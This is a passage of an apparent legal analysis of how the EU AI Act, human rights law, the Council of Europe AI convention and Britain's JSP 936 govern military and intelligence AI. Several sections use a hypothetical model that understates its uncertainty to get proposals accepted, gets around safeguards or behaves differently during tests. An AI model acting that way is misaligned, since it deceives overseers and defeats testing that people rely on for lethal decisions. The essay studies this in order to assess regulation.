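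The best reply comes from the *La Quadrature du Net* judgment itself, in which the Court contrasted the electronic privacy directive with the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The 1995 directive had excluded security and defence without distinguishing between states and companies. In 2006, the Court had accepted that this exclusion could cover airlines sending passenger data to a foreign government to fight terrorism. Article 2(3) of the AI Act is worded much more like the 1995 directive, and its drafters seem to have chosen the kind of exclusion that the Court had already accepted.

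The reply is stronger on the text of the AI Act. The 2020 rulings stopped governments from escaping an EU law that covered their suppliers, but they did not oblige the EU to cover those suppliers in every new law. Constantino and van der Linden are right that the EU could have regulated this field, but it chose not to.

The rulings could still narrow the exclusion by limiting what counts as "national security". In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilize a country, such as terrorism. Ordinary serious crime and general risks to public order fall under "public security", which the AI Act covers. A tool for finding terrorists would probably qualify for the exclusion, but one for screening all asylum seekers for possible offenses probably would not.

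Vogiatzoglou points out that this line is hard to apply. The Court's distinction depends on how serious and immediate a threat is, which a supplier cannot know when it puts a product on the market. Police and intelligence agencies also increasingly work together. The word "exclusively" should help when they share a tool, because a tool that each uses for its own purposes isn't exclusively for national security.

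### Duties on general-purpose models

The main exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems". The act distinguishes these from general-purpose models, which become components of a system when a company adds an interface and other software. The same article's exclusions for scientific research and for development before release both refer to "AI systems or AI models". Because the drafters explicitly excluded models there, the natural reading is that a developer's duties for its model still apply even if an army is among its customers.

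These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists the annexes that specify the required technical file on the model and the information for companies that build it into their own systems. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The act adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Their developers must:

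- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model against theft and tampering

This part of the act clearly covers misalignment, unlike most of the rules on military AI. Recital 110 includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that developers should consider. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice for these developers requires signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control. The code is voluntary, and the 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", but developers that don't sign must still meet the act's duties in some other way.

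A government or developer could argue that the duties don't apply to a model supplied only to a defense ministry. The Council wrote its exclusion before negotiators had settled the rules on general-purpose models, so the omission of models may have been an oversight. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system but regulate its most important component. The opening part of Article 2(3), which protects the states' powers over national security, isn't limited to AI systems either. A court might accept these arguments for a model an intelligence agency had commissioned for itself. They are much less persuasive for a model the developer also sells to the public, because regulating it hardly affects any state's power over national security.

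The Commission alone enforces these duties for public models, so a civilian regulator oversees models that European armies use. The Commission can demand a developer's documents and test the model, but Article 2(3) prevents it from examining how an army uses the model.

The act's duties on model developers would help somewhat if a developer discovered that its model understated its uncertainty to get its proposals accepted. The developer would have to consider the fault in its risk assessment and update the information it provides to companies that build on the model. A contractor that had put the model into targeting software could reasonably ask for the same information, but the developer might answer that the contractor has no right to it because the software is exempt. The act would not require the army to stop using the software.

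### Other law that still applies

Human rights law has no general exclusion for national security. The European Convention on Human Rights, which covers every EU member state and Britain, lets a government interfere with private life for security reasons only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required safeguards at every stage of bulk interception, including independent authorization at the start and independent review afterward. An agency that used a model to select which intercepted messages analysts read would struggle to meet that standard if it could not explain or check how the messages were selected.

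EU data protection law may also apply. It has its own exclusion for national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the 2020 rulings limit that exclusion to purely governmental work. If an agency's AI uses personal data that an internet company collected, the law would therefore still cover at least part of the process. It would protect people's data but would not require tests of the model's aims.

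Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Every EU member state has joined the protocol. The armed drone would clearly need such a review. Software that only proposes targets might not, since a state could say that it is neither a weapon nor a method of warfare. Each state carries out its own reviews, and the protocol specifies no tests and doesn't require states to publish the reviews. Constantino and van der Linden also warn that courts usually enforce the law of war years later, if at all.

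The EU's one specific rule on autonomous weapons is a funding restriction. The European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for joint military research and development from 2021 to 2027, cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people. The rule exempts early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. A consortium seeking a grant must therefore keep a human in control of such decisions, a firmer requirement than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Governments can still fund the same weapons from their national budgets.

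The national rules that govern these excluded uses vary. Constantino and van der Linden describe the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, which requires the intelligence services to ensure that their data are accurate and complete and their algorithms trustworthy. They suggest that these duties may roughly match the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy. They are less confident about states with a record of questionable surveillance, where the exclusion leaves citizens dependent on the same national rules that did not protect them before.

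### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treats defense and national security differently.

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defense. The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the Council's founding statute, which keeps defense out of the organization's work. For national security, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that the state's activities respect international law, including human rights, and its democratic institutions. A government may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, whereas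 the AI Act gives it no such choice.

The condition adds little protection in practice because human rights treaties already bind the states that have joined them, but it could help a court or parliament reject the claim that national security puts an agency beyond human rights law. An earlier draft would have exempted only the protection of "essential" security interests, according to Constantino and van der Linden. Critics could have argued over that word, though each government would presumably have decided for itself which interests were essential.

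*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, calls the convention's exclusion a "blanket exemption". According to the official explanatory report, the exclusion applies whatever type of body does the work, so private contractors benefit too, as they do under the AI Act.

A state that applied the convention to its intelligence agencies anyway would have fairly general duties. It would need measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, monitor AI systems in use and, "where appropriate", test them before first use and after significant changes. An agency could find a misaligned model this way, but the convention doesn't mention misalignment.

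### Britain's JSP 936

Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its Ministry of Defence has written some of the most detailed public rules for military AI. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive to the ministry's own staff, and any step it says they "must" take is compulsory. The ministry describes the directive as its principal policy for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

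JSP 936 defines its scope by risk and military need. It expressly covers language models in personnel work, image recognition for surveillance, AI for command and control, and decision support, but not search engines or low-risk office tools. It would therefore apply to the payroll assistant, the strike proposals and the armed drone, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers only the drone. Message summaries would come under JSP 936 if military intelligence produced them, but not if GCHQ did, because GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, belongs to a different department.

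Each project must assess its ethical risks at the start and again after major changes, and the resulting rating determines who must approve the project. Minor and moderate risks stay within the part of the ministry that runs the project, major ones go to a department-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating is supposed to reflect the risk that remains once safeguards are "working as intended". This could understate the danger from a misaligned model, which might get around the safeguards.

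JSP 936's testing rules are more specific than anything in the public text of NSPM-11. Staff must test AI throughout the conditions it is meant for, including rare cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. They must test old and new behavior after an update, and monitor performance in use. JSP 936 acknowledges that nobody may be able to explain a particular output and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. This works less well if a model behaves differently during tests.

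Under its most useful rule on misalignment, the ministry must take an operational system out of use if it behaves "outside the acceptable bounds", and keep it out of use until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. The rule applies whatever the cause, so it would cover a targeting model that had learned to understate its uncertainty. NSPM-11 does not require the Pentagon to withdraw systems in this way.

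Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must name a senior officer for responsible AI and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, with evidence that auditors can check. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported that every part had appointed an officer by 2025.

The ministry can depart from these rules more easily than their wording suggests. The cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the necessary tools did not yet exist. Projects that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. JSP 936 names no single official who must approve such a change, sets no expiry date for it and requires no report to Parliament. Outsiders also cannot see how staff rate risks. The online guide *JSP 936*, from a project with the ministry's research laboratory, lists the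 risk-assessment toolkit as unavailable to the public.

These rules will probably be hardest to apply to frontier models, because Britain buys many of them from American companies. The ministry must have the same confidence in a purchased model as in one it built, and must satisfy itself that foreign AI meets British policy. If too much risk remains after it reviews the evidence, it must not adopt the model. Taken literally, that could rule out a model whose developer refused to share its safety tests, but a project team that badly wanted the model could try to adapt the requirement instead.
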